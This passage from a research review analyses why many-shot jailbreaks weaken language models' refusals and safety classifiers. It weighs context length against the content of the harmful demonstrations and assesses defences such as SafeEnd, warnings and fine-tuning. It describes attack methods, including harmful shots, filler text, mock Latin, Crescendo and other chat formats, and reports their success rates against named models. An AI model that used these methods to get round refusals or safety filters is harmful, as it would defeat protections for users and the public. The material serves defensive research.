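With Wikipedia text, the average detection rate fell 50.9 points, from 76.0% at 256 words to 25.1% at 32,768. With copies, it fell 17.9 points, from 85.4% to 67.5%. Copies don't dilute the harm, so the second drop measures the effect of length alone. If the two effects add up, length accounts for about a third of the loss with Wikipedia text and the shrinking share of harmful text for the rest. Length may account for more of the loss than that, because every extra copy also gives the classifier another chance to detect the harm.

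The Wikipedia text mostly caused the classifiers to miss harm, and their accuracy on safe passages dropped by only 1.3 points on average. The size of the effect varied widely. WildGuard's detection rate fell from 86% to 0.1%, while the rate for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-SafeGuard fell from 84% to 69%.

Nearly all of a many-shot prompt is harmful, so it resembles the copies more than the Wikipedia inputs. Chen and colleagues ran six classifiers on real many-shot prompts, and detection fell from 93.3% at around 4,000 words to 39.4% for the longest prompts, which had up to 58,000. This suggests that detection depends on more than the share of harmful text. The demonstrations themselves seem to have caused some of the drop. One classifier, YuFeng-XGuard, gave invalid output on 88.1% of the many-shot prompts, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the demonstrations hijacking it. But that classifier can't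 account for the whole drop, because the other five caught at most 47% of the longest prompts.

### Where the classifiers' attention goes

For the same six classifiers, Chen and colleagues measured attention from the token at which the classifier gives its verdict, averaged over all heads and layers. Between the shortest and longest inputs, attention to the unsafe passage fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1 with Wikipedia text but rose with copies.

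The inputs had grown 128-fold, so the classifiers held on to the passage far better than they would have if they had weighted all words alike. In the earlier attention formula, a 100-word passage would lose attention at this rate if its words scored about 4.4 to 5.1 higher than the surrounding text. The invented advantage of 5 was therefore not far off, at least for classifiers. (The estimate is crude, because it treats an average over many heads as a single softmax.)

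The margin between the classifiers' scores for "unsafe" and "safe" also shrank with Wikipedia text but showed no systematic change with copies. Attention, margin and detection were positively correlated across the 48 combinations of classifier and length, even after Chen and colleagues controlled for length. They describe this as consistent with a causal chain but not proof of one.

Their interventions are better evidence. Hiding the Wikipedia text, so that a classifier could attend only to the unsafe passage and the fixed template, raised detection on long inputs from 47.8% to 70.2%. Amplifying attention to the passage eightfold in the 5% of heads that track such passages best raised detection by 6.4 points, while the same change in randomly chosen heads had no benefit. Lost attention therefore causes some of the failures, although restoring it in those heads produced little more than a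 quarter of the gain from hiding the text.

Chen and colleagues also let the classifiers see an equal number of Wikipedia tokens in place of the unsafe passage, and detection fell to 24.0%. They conclude that the earlier recovery came from preserving the evidence of harm, not from shortening the input. But any classifier should flag fewer inputs when it can't see the harmful text, so this control is weak evidence about the effect of length. The inputs filled with copies are a better test of that.

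### From classifiers to chat models

A classifier only has to recognise harm, whereas a chat model also has to refuse and otherwise be helpful. Still, developers build these classifiers by fine-tuning general models, and Chen and colleagues compared each of the six with the model it was built from. Largely the same attention heads tracked the unsafe passage in both, but fine-tuning had strengthened them. At 32,768 words, the best-tracking heads gave the passage 1.8% of their attention in Llama-3.1-8B and 9.4% in Llama Guard 3, which Meta built from it. A chat model should therefore be more exposed to dilution than its classifier.

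The same comparison is some evidence against the idea that attention share decides whether a chat model refuses. The best-tracking heads in Qwen2.5-7B put 5.7% of their attention on the passage, about three times the figure for Llama-3.1-8B. But in Kim and colleagues' tests at full length, Qwen2.5-7B was much easier to jailbreak. The prompts were very different, so this evidence is weak.

Two other results suggest caution about applying the classifier findings to chat models. Classifiers detected unsafe passages 1.7 to 4.5 points better alongside Wikipedia text on the same subject than alongside unrelated text, whereas Shah and colleagues found that related text weakened Llama-3.1-8B's refusals much more. In prompts of 16,384 words, classifiers also detected passages at the start or end about 31 points more often than passages further in. The target request in a many-shot prompt sits at the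 end, where dilution should do less harm. That advantage shrank at 32,768 words, where detection of passages at the very end dropped from 55% to 31%.

### The refusal component during long reasoning

Zhao and colleagues measured the refusal signal directly in Qwen3-14B, a model that reasons at length before it answers. They averaged the model's activations over harmful instructions, did the same for harmless ones, and took the difference between the averages as the refusal direction. They chose the version from layer 25 of 40 because removing it reduced refusals the most. The refusal component is then

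$$R = h \cdot v$$

Here $h$ is the model's activation at the last token and $v$ is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. A larger dot product $R$ means a stronger refusal signal.

Changing the direction changed whether the model refused, which suggests that the direction controls refusal and doesn't merely accompany it. Removing it from the activations raised attack success on harmful instructions from 11% to 91%. Adding it on harmless instructions cut compliance from 94% to 1%.

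The researchers gave the model a request, let it produce 47,000 tokens of harmless reasoning, and cut material from the middle to make versions as short as 1,000 tokens. The refusal component for harmful requests shrank as the reasoning got longer, most of all in the late layers. For harmless requests, it stayed fairly stable. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B showed a weaker version of the same trend between 1,000 and 8,000 tokens.

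Zhao and colleagues attribute the decline to attention. They divided the attention on the harmful request by the attention on the harmless part of the prompt, and this ratio fell from 0.190 to 0.158 as the reasoning grew from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens. Simple dilution wouldn't change the ratio, because extra tokens in a softmax reduce attention to both parts in the same proportion. The model must therefore have scored the harmful request lower relative to the harmless part. Presumably reasoning about the harmless material kept drawing attention back to it, which would be an effect of the added text's content.

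They also picked the 60 heads whose ratio fell most consistently as the reasoning grew. Disabling six of these weakened the refusal component more than disabling six random heads, and heads in layers 15 to 23 mattered more than later ones. This is good evidence that the selected heads support refusal, but weaker evidence that long reasoning suppresses refusal through them, because they did not restore the heads' attention at 47,000 tokens to see whether the refusal component recovered.

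The result is also hard to apply to many-shot prompts, because the added text comes after the request. With 47,000 tokens of added text, the last token is that far from the request, whereas in a many-shot prompt it is only a few tokens away, however many shots come first. The experiment also didn't test a different kind of text of the same length, so it can't separate the effect of the number of tokens from the effect of the reasoning's subject.

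Measurements at the last token can also mislead because a weak refusal signal there could mean either that the model never formed one or that it formed one earlier and the signal faded. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) intervened on activations at each position in 40 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts and recorded how often this triggered a refusal. The effect peaked in the middle of the sequence, weakened, and recovered only partly at the last token.

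### Activation drift under harmful shots

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the LongGuard researchers, provide the main internal evidence for learning in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*. They placed 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful shots before the same harmful request and recorded the activation at the final token in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

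To plot the activations, they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. They fitted two such directions to standalone harmful and harmless prompts, then plotted the request along them. The request lay among the harmful prompts with one shot and entirely on the harmless side with 16. Intermediate shot counts fell between these points in the right order, as the content explanation predicts if each shot adds a little evidence.

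But Chen, Zhang and colleagues ran no controls with harmless shots or with filler of the same length. Sixteen harmful shots show more compliance than one, and they also take up more tokens. The drift could therefore come from learning from the demonstrations, from a refusal signal that fades as any text accumulates, or from both.

The short prompts make pure dilution less likely. Sixteen shots come to a few thousand tokens at most, and in the earlier toy model the request still gets most of the attention at 2,000 tokens. However, Kim and colleagues found that 2,000 to 16,000 tokens of harmless text raised attack success on Llama-3.1-8B, though after a role-play instruction. Harmless text could plausibly shift the activations too.

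The missing experiment would put the same request after harmful shots, harmless shots and mock Latin, all with the same number of tokens. Dai and Patel found that harmless shots made Llama-3.1-8B refuse more when combined with harmful ones. They changed only the prompt and did not examine activations. If the map reflects refusal, those harmless shots should move the request back towards the harmful side. A second check would use the public shots that barely affected Llama-3.1-8B in Kim and colleagues' tests. If those shots produced the same drift, the drift could not explain why other shots succeed.

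The position on the map also doesn't match the models' behavior, since most attacks evidently still failed after the activations had crossed to the harmless side. Qwen2.5-7B's activations had crossed completely by 16 shots, but when Chen, Zhang and colleagues varied the number of shots, the attack succeeded only 22% of the time at 32 shots. Their main results table gives 39.5% for 32 shots, a rate that the experiment varying the number of shots reached only at 256.

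### The drift as a form of fine-tuning

Chen, Zhang and colleagues explain the drift by treating the shots as training data. Earlier theoretical work showed that a transformer reading examples can behave roughly as though someone had fine-tuned it on them. Applied to harmful shots, their approximation for the shift in the request's activation $Z(x)$ is

$$\Delta Z(x) \approx -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_\theta Z(x)\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_i$$

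Here $N$ is the number of shots, $\eta$ is a step size, $\theta$ is the model's weights, and $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the loss on the harmful answer in shot $i$, which is low when the model assigns that answer a high probability. Each gradient $\nabla_\theta$ describes how a quantity responds to small changes in the weights.

The formula gives the direction of the drift but not how it grows with the number of shots. Because it divides the sum by $N$, sixteen similar shots move the activation no further than one does, unless $\eta$ grows with the number of shots. Their equation for real fine-tuning adds up the gradients without dividing. The formula therefore explains the step-by-step movement they observed only under an assumption about $\eta$ that they don't test.

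The derivation does not require the shots to be harmful. A harmless shot would contribute the gradient for its own answer, which would generally point in a different direction from a harmful shot's gradient. The theory therefore makes a definite prediction for a control with harmless shots, but that control was not run. Whether the defence built on the theory succeeds is a separate question.

### Content that moves activations without much length

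Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* that a few exchanges can reorganise a model's activations while a long text leaves them nearly unchanged. In the activations of Google's Gemma 3 27B, they found a direction that separated true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. After three exchanges in which the assistant agreed to give the opposite answer to every question, false answers scored higher on that direction than true ones.

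They then fitted a direction designed to withstand this trick and replayed longer conversations. After one in which the assistant claimed spiritual powers, the direction reversed for questions on that subject, and the model's accuracy on them fell from 77.8% to 0%. Its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95%. They also asked another model for a ten-page science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun. That story barely changed the direction, even for questions about the story.

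In another conversation, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the direction flipped each time the speaker changed. Context length only increases, so it can't explain a change that keeps reversing. Lampinen and colleagues think the model's activations follow the role it is playing. The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and small in the 4-billion one, which fits Anil and colleagues' finding that larger models learn faster from shots. These experiments did not involve refusals.

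Measurements that use a fixed direction also become less reliable as the context grows. In some conversations, pushing the activations along the same direction had opposite effects on behaviour at different points. A refusal direction derived from short prompts might not mean the same thing after 47,000 tokens of reasoning or 16 harmful shots.

### Recognising harm without refusing

The model may still represent a request as harmful after it drifts to the "harmless" side. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) studied attacks that build up over as many as ten turns on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They found a direction that separated harmful conversations from harmless ones more clearly as the attacks went on. It was only weakly aligned with the direction that separates successful attacks from failed ones.

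Husieva and Alvarez included the kind of control that the drift experiment lacked. They put the same harmful and harmless requests after harmless filler turns, matching the depth of a real attack. Directions from the real attacks separated harmful from harmless requests more reliably than directions from the filler conversations, so the number of preceding turns doesn't explain the clearer signal. The signal may be clearer simply because the later turns of these attacks state the harmful aim more openly. The analysis is correlational, and no one has repeated it with hundreds of shots.

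Earlier research found that the last token of an instruction mostly reflects whether the request is harmful, while the end-of-turn marker mostly reflects whether the model will refuse. The drift experiment recorded the final token. If that token was the end-of-turn marker, the map may show the model becoming less likely to refuse while still representing the request as harmful.

A pruning experiment gives some support to the view that the model learns from the demonstrations. Orgad and colleagues pruned weights from two Qwen models, targeting a mechanism for producing harmful responses. Harmfulness stayed almost flat up to 256 shots in the pruned models, while it rose with the number of shots in the unpruned ones. So the shots have little effect without those weights. But if long filler text weakened refusal, the resulting harmful answers would presumably depend on the same weights, and the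 experiment has no filler condition to distinguish the two explanations.

### Interference between features

No published study appears to have measured superposition interference in many-shot prompts. The evidence that interference makes models vulnerable comes mostly from toy models. Shi and colleagues describe one in which small input changes did over three times as much damage once superposition had formed. In others they describe, the number of features per dimension had a correlation of about 0.99 with vulnerability, though they note that this result relies on a proxy with untested confounds.

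A measurement in a chat model could split the refusal reading into two parts:

$$R = a_r + \sum_{j \neq r} a_j \cos\theta_j$$

Here $a_r$ is the strength of the refusal feature, $a_j$ is the strength of each other active feature, and $\theta_j$ is the angle between that feature's direction and the refusal direction. Dilution lowers $a_r$, while interference leaves $a_r$ unchanged and makes the sum more negative.

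Suppose the reading is 10 for the request alone and 4 at the end of a long prompt. Sixty other features of strength 10, each with a cosine of −0.01, would account for the drop. If the signs of those cosines were random, the overlaps would mostly cancel and typically shift the reading by less than 1. Interference can therefore weaken refusal this much only if the features that a text activates tend to have negative cosines with the refusal direction.

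Researchers could estimate the two parts with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks an activation into individual features. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) reports that the 25 most important features in its analysis of Llama-3.1-8B all weakened under jailbreaks, and that only six were active in any jailbroken training example. This looks more like a falling $a_r$ than interference from new features, but it isn't decisive. An autoencoder also reads features by projection, so overlap with other features can make an active feature look weak.

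A causal test would have to change the overlap between the refusal direction and the features that the filler activates. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* forced one class's direction in toy models to stay perpendicular to all the others, and attacks between the remaining classes then no longer altered that class's inputs. An equivalent test in a chat model would make the refusal direction perpendicular to the filler's features and check whether refusals return.

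Doing this cleanly in a language model may be difficult. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) reports an attempt to make features more nearly perpendicular, and scores how well the model's text matched a reference. With the strongest setting, the score rose from 0.761 to 0.819 on a dataset about animals but did not improve on one about locations.

Kim and colleagues found that essays and mock Latin worked best on different models, which allows a test of whether interference is responsible. If it is, the sum in the equation should be more negative for essays on the Qwen model and for mock Latin on the Llama model.

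## What safety training and defences reveal about the cause

Safety training and defences can help test what causes many-shot jailbreaking. If a defence stops the attack without shortening the prompt, token count alone can't have caused it. If training makes a model resist harmful shots but not filler of the same length, shots and filler probably work in different ways. However, most researchers ran these tests to stop the attack, and few included the comparisons needed to separate the effect of length from that of content.

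### Training that raises the intercept

Anil and colleagues measured how two kinds of training changed the attack's power law. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce chosen answers, and in reinforcement learning, it learns from the scores its own answers receive. Both raised the intercept, making harmful answers less likely before any shots, but neither reduced the slope.

A higher intercept can still buy a lot of protection. With the floor $K$ at zero, the number of shots an attacker needs to bring the negative log-likelihood down to a given level is

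$$n = \left(\frac{C}{\text{NLL}}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

Adding 1 to the intercept, $\log C$, multiplies the number of shots needed, $n$, by $e^{1/\alpha}$, which is 7.4 if $\alpha$ is 0.5 and about 22,000 if it is 0.1. Anil and colleagues accept that this might be enough to protect a model with a limited context window, but point out that an attacker can lower the intercept again by adding another kind of jailbreak.

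The researchers also trained models on the attack itself. In the supervised version, the model saw attacks of up to ten shots followed by safe answers. In the reinforcement learning version, many-shot prompts replaced the usual harmlessness prompts for a smaller Claude 2.0 model. Increasing their share to as much as half of the training mix made no real difference. In both versions, the intercept rose but the slope did not change.

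Both explanations can account for safety training increasing the number of shots a jailbreak needs without preventing it. In the log-odds model, which attributes the jailbreak to the content of the demonstrations, training lowers the starting odds of a harmful answer, but each shot still adds as much evidence as before. In the dilution model, which attributes it to context length, training strengthens the refusal signal, but each extra token still weakens it.

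Anil and colleagues also ran a more informative control in the same experiment, measuring how likely a safe answer became after a series of safe examples. As training went on, the negative log-likelihood of safe answers stopped falling with more examples, while that of harmful answers after harmful examples kept falling. Kim and colleagues distrust this measure because it tends to fall as any context grows. If context growth alone explained the result, both values should have fallen. The control is imperfect, because a model that already gives safe answers has little left to learn from examples of them, and the prompts had at most 30 shots.

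### Before and after instruction tuning

Kim and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B with its untuned base model. Harmful shots worked on the base model, but harmless ones did not. On the tuned model, harmful shots worked less well than on the base model and harmless ones worked better. Kim and colleagues describe this as an inverse relationship that needs more study.

The base model's resistance to harmless shots provides little evidence about whether context length weakens refusal, because a base model has had no refusal training. It continues the text in front of it. After harmful exchanges it writes another harmful answer, and after trivia and algebra it may ramble, which a judge would not count as a success. The comparison is therefore good evidence that harmful shots work through imitation in the base model.

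Dai and Patel had better material for studying training, because the Allen Institute for AI publishes OLMo-3.1-32B at several stages of the process. They repeated their test of adding harmless shots to a fixed number of harmful ones on three checkpoints. The first came after supervised fine-tuning, the second after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one, and the third was the finished model, after further reinforcement learning.

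| OLMo-3.1-32B checkpoint | $\beta_2$ | p-value | Effect of 32 harmless shots on 50% compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | +0.092 | $10^{-39}$ | 58% |
| After preference optimisation | −0.011 | 0.13 | 49% |
| Finished model | −0.012 | 0.11 | 49% |

The p-values imply that the first two coefficients differ by about ten standard errors, so the change is real. The final stage lowered compliance overall but did not change the effect of harmless shots.

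A longer prompt made the supervised checkpoint comply more, which fits the length explanation. It also fits the looser content explanation, in which any helpful exchange teaches a general habit of compliance. Dai and Patel prefer something like the second reading, and suggest that at this stage the model's safety is entangled with its general cooperativeness. The results after preference optimisation support them. Preference optimisation teaches a model which answers are better, so it could plausibly teach the model to distinguish helping with a recipe from helping with a weapon, but there is no obvious reason why it would fix a weakness in handling long prompts.

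Dai and Patel call preference optimisation the critical stage, but they end their discussion of the result by claiming only that the change coincides with that stage. The weaker claim is safer because the stage also introduced new training data, and OLMo is the only model family they could test this way.

### Does training remove the content effect and leave length?

These results, together with Meta's training against many-shot attacks, suggest the hypothesis that training on harmful demonstrations removes the effect of content, leaving only the effect of length in the finished model. In the earlier formula that combined the two causes, such training would push $\gamma$, the strength of the shots as evidence, towards zero. This would explain why Anil and colleagues found that the demonstrations had an effect in 2023 models, while Kim and colleagues, testing later models, found mostly an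 effect of length.

Some of the evidence points to safety training. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports successful defence against attacks of up to 256 shots, and Llama-3.1-70B resisted attacks of that length in Kim and colleagues' main test. Filler was much more effective than harmful shots against Llama-3.1-8B. Even the tiny Llama-3.2-1B resisted harmful shots but gave way to mock Latin and repeated exchanges. Because this pattern appears across Meta's models, their shared training is a likely cause.

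But the hypothesis has trouble with several other results:

- If $\gamma$ were zero, harmful shots would work exactly as well as other text of the same length. On Llama-3.1-8B they worked much worse, so the training seems to have turned them into a cue for refusal.
- At full length, Llama-3.1-70B gave way far more often after harmful shots or mock Latin than after essays. A leftover length effect should have been about the same for all three.
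- Harmful shots still work on the finished Llama-3.1-8B when the attacker uses other material or the model's own chat format. Chen, Zhang and colleagues reached 63.5% on it with 64 shots.
- OLMo changed in the opposite way. Its training removed the effect of harmless shots, while harmful shots still raised compliance in the finished model.

Meta's training probably taught the Llama models to recognise and refuse one pattern, a long run of varied harmful exchanges. An attacker can then get past this defence by using new text, another format or more tokens than the training covered. If this is right, harmless filler works because the training didn't cover it, and length needn't be the reason the original attack worked.

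The right way to test this is to compare versions of the same finished model with and without training against the attack. Comparing a base model with a finished one can't test it, because the two differ in too many ways, including their chat format and safety training.

### Fine-tuning that flattened the slope

Ackerman and Panickssery fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 examples, including many-shot attacks that end with the assistant refusing or answering politely, ordinary conversations, and number sequences for the model to continue. They also tested input sanitisation, in which the company running the model strips the official role markers from a user's message, so an attacker has to mark the speakers with made-up labels.

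The table shows the share of answers that Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged appropriate after 48 shots (28 for the third dataset).

| Dataset | Original model | Made-up labels only | Fine-tuning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions 1 | 56% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Harmful questions 2 | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Harmful questions 3 | 79% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Insults | 4% | 27% | 100% | 99% |

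Fine-tuning also flattened the power law, contrary to what Anil and colleagues found. The slope went from −0.013 to +0.001 on the insults and became clearly positive (+0.010) on the second set of harmful questions, where each extra harmful shot made the harmful answer slightly less likely. The second and third sets of questions were not in the training data, so the model had not simply memorised the attacks.

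Ackerman and Panickssery think their training worked better because it included attacks with made-up labels. The number of shots in the training attacks may matter as much. Anil and colleagues trained on up to ten shots and tested on up to 30, so they measured whether the training carries over to longer attacks. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 49 shots of harmful questions, or 65 of insults, and tested on at most 48. Their flat slope shows that training works over the range it covers. It is unknown whether the result would hold at 500 shots, and they estimate that the first set of questions would start to jailbreak the tuned model at about 256 shots, or 32,000 tokens.

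The tuned model kept its ability to learn from examples, doing as well as the original on a task that can only be solved by working out a rule from the prompt. Anil and colleagues had worried that if the attack and ordinary in-context learning share a mechanism, blocking the attack might damage in-context learning. The result suggests that a model can still learn from its prompt without learning from the shots to comply with harmful requests. That is easier to understand if the attack works through the content of the shots rather than the length of the context.

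None of this tests the leftover length effect, because Ackerman and Panickssery used only short prompts and never put harmless text or mock Latin before a harmful request. If the hypothesis is right, Kim and colleagues' filler should work as well on the tuned model as it did before tuning.

### The same text with different labels

The second column of the table is some of the most direct evidence against length as the cause of jailbreak success in short prompts. Changing the role labels kept the harmful exchanges and left the prompt about as long as before, but it cut the share of inappropriate answers on the first dataset from 44% to 1%.

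This result is also awkward for a simple form of the content explanation, because the harmful words were all still there, but the model had lost the signal that an assistant like itself had written the answers. A result in the paper's appendix also suggests that this signal matters. When Ackerman and Panickssery also trained the model to predict the invented assistant's replies as part of the user's message, the slopes flattened remarkably. They dropped the method because the model might pick up bad behaviour from predicting such text. They had hoped it would help the model distinguish real speakers from fake ones. If that is why it worked, the attack depends on the model mistaking the invented assistant for itself.

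The insults are the exception. Even with made-up labels, only 27% of the answers were appropriate by Claude's grading, though 46% were by GPT-4 Turbo's. That test involves no refusal, so picking up the pattern weakly may be enough to produce insults. The protection from made-up labels may also not extend to larger models, since unfamiliar labels seemed to strengthen the attack on Claude 2.0.

### A warning and a set of refusals

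Anil and colleagues tried two defences that only add text to the prompt. One put 20 harmful questions before the attack, each with a refusal written by Claude 2.0. The other added a paragraph before the attack to warn the model that the coming question might be a trick, and a one-sentence reminder after the target request.

Against 205-shot attacks, the refusals cut attack success from 61% to 54%, and the warning cut it to 2%. The main text says these figures are for deceptive requests, while the appendix describes 256 questions from all the harm categories. The appendix is probably right, since the undefended rate of 61% is closer to the main experiment's rate across the four categories (about 59%) than to its rate on deceptive requests (72.7%).

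Both defences made the prompt longer, yet the one with the warning almost eliminated the attack. The model could therefore still recognise and refuse harmful requests in prompts of up to 70,000 tokens. This rules out the simplest length explanation, that a model loses its safety training beyond a certain number of tokens.

The reminder's effect doesn't rule out dilution. In the earlier toy model, a 20-token request whose tokens each score 5 above the rest gets about 4.1% of the attention among 70,000 other tokens, which is below the invented 5% threshold for refusal. Adding a 15-token reminder with the same scores would raise the combined share of safety-relevant text to 6.9%, and the model would refuse again. The content explanation can also account for the effect, by treating the reminder as strong evidence that this assistant has principles.

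The comparison between the two defences is also confounded, because they differ in position as well as in type. All the refusals came before the attack, tens of thousands of tokens from the model's reply, while part of the warning came right at the end. Shah and colleagues had found that a model is more likely to refuse a harmful request when the request is close to the reply, and a warning may also work better there.

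### One refusal after the request

Chen, Zhang and colleagues directly tested whether the position of a refusal example matters. Their defence, SafeEnd, adds one fixed exchange to every prompt, a harmful question followed by a refusal, and normally puts it after the target request. On Llama-3.1-8B, they also tried putting the exchange at the beginning of the prompt and among the harmful shots. The attacks they tested included Crescendo, which escalates gradually over several turns of conversation. The table gives attack success rates on requests from two public benchmarks.

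| Where the refusal stands | Many-shot, HarmBench | Many-shot, AdvBench | Crescendo, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added refusal | 63.5% | 74.8% | 77.0% |
| Start | 58.0% | 69.0% | 71.5% |
| Middle | 42.5% | 51.2% | 55.8% |
| End | 4.2% | 4.5% | 0.0% |

The three positions give prompts with the same text and the same number of tokens, so neither total length nor total content can explain the differences. A refusal at the start lowered the HarmBench rate by 5.5 points, similar to the seven-point drop from 20 refusals at the start in Anil and colleagues' test. Position probably explains most of the large gap between their two defences.

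The result is also a problem for the theory behind SafeEnd. Chen, Zhang and colleagues treat the shots as a kind of temporary fine-tuning and the refusal as a correction in the other direction. They argue that one refusal can outweigh many harmful shots because safety training has made the model respond especially strongly to refusals. But their formula adds up the contributions of the demonstrations, so its result doesn't depend on their order. The refusal changed the log-odds by −0.23 at the start of the HarmBench prompt and by −3.7 at the end, sixteen times as much. Any theory that fits has to give far more weight to recent text, as Dai and Patel's experiments with shot order also showed.

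Another doubt is that adding a different question and a refusal after the target request might stop the attack only because the model treats the conversation as having moved on, without any recovery of its judgement. Tests on ordinary tasks make this less likely, because the model evidently still answers the question that came before the refusal. With the same exchange added, Llama-3.1-8B's score on school mathematics problems went from 78.1 to 77.8, and it wrongly refused 9.2% of the harmless but alarming-sounding questions in one benchmark, compared with 9.0% before.

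SafeEnd stopped Crescendo completely, even though Crescendo does not rely on hundreds of invented exchanges. A refusal next to the reply therefore seems to make a model refuse after almost any kind of manipulation, which limits what SafeEnd can show about the cause of many-shot jailbreaks.

Repeating the target request at the end of the prompt would be a more informative test. It would restore the request's share of attention without adding evidence about how the assistant behaves, so jailbreak success should drop if dilution is the cause and hardly change if content is. Takehi and colleagues tried something similar with tool-using models, and refusals recovered somewhat. Running the test after hundreds of harmful shots, and again after the same number of tokens of essays, would show whether refusals weaken for the same reason in both cases.

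### Training on long contexts

Safety training has also targeted context length. *LongSafety: Enhance Safety for Long-Context LLMs* (2024), a separate project from the LongSafety benchmark, fine-tuned Llama, Qwen and InternLM models on safety examples set in long contexts. The models then declined harmful requests that they had answered before.

This fits the idea that refusals fail at lengths that safety training did not cover. It fits pure dilution less well, because training does not change the request's share of the prompt, although it could strengthen the attention heads that find the request. But long safety examples teach a model about harmful content and length at the same time. To isolate length, researchers would have to train one copy of a model on short safety examples and another on the same examples padded with neutral text, then attack both with harmful shots and with filler.

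### Newer models

Many-shot attacks work less well on newer commercial models than they did in 2023, when 20 shots were enough to jailbreak GPT-4. In Chen, Zhang and colleagues' tests in 2026, the attack succeeded on about 10% of requests to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With 256 shots, it succeeded on 10.7% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% to DeepSeek-V3. Crescendo succeeded on every AdvBench request to GPT-4o, so the newer models resist only some kinds of attack.

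It isn't clear that training produced this resistance. Kim and colleagues left most commercial models out of their study because safety filters around the model interfere with the analysis, and a filter that blocks obviously harmful prompts would easily catch a long series of harmful exchanges. Chen, Zhang and colleagues also don't report a success rate without shots for GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 10% could be the rate at which these models answer such requests without shots, in which case the shots had no effect.

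Harmful demonstrations still affect models newer than these, even when the prompt is far too short for length to matter. In the experiments with images and text, a dozen harmful shots more than quadrupled the success rate on GPT-5.4. Long unrelated text has had a less consistent effect. The old books weakened Gemini 3 Flash's refusals of explicit requests but not those of GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. If training had removed the effect of content and left the effect of length, long unrelated text should weaken refusals more consistently than short prompts with harmful demonstrations.

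The prompts in these tests were much shorter than current models can read. The longest many-shot prompts had 256 shots, half the number at which Llama-3.1-70B's refusals collapsed in Kim and colleagues' main test.
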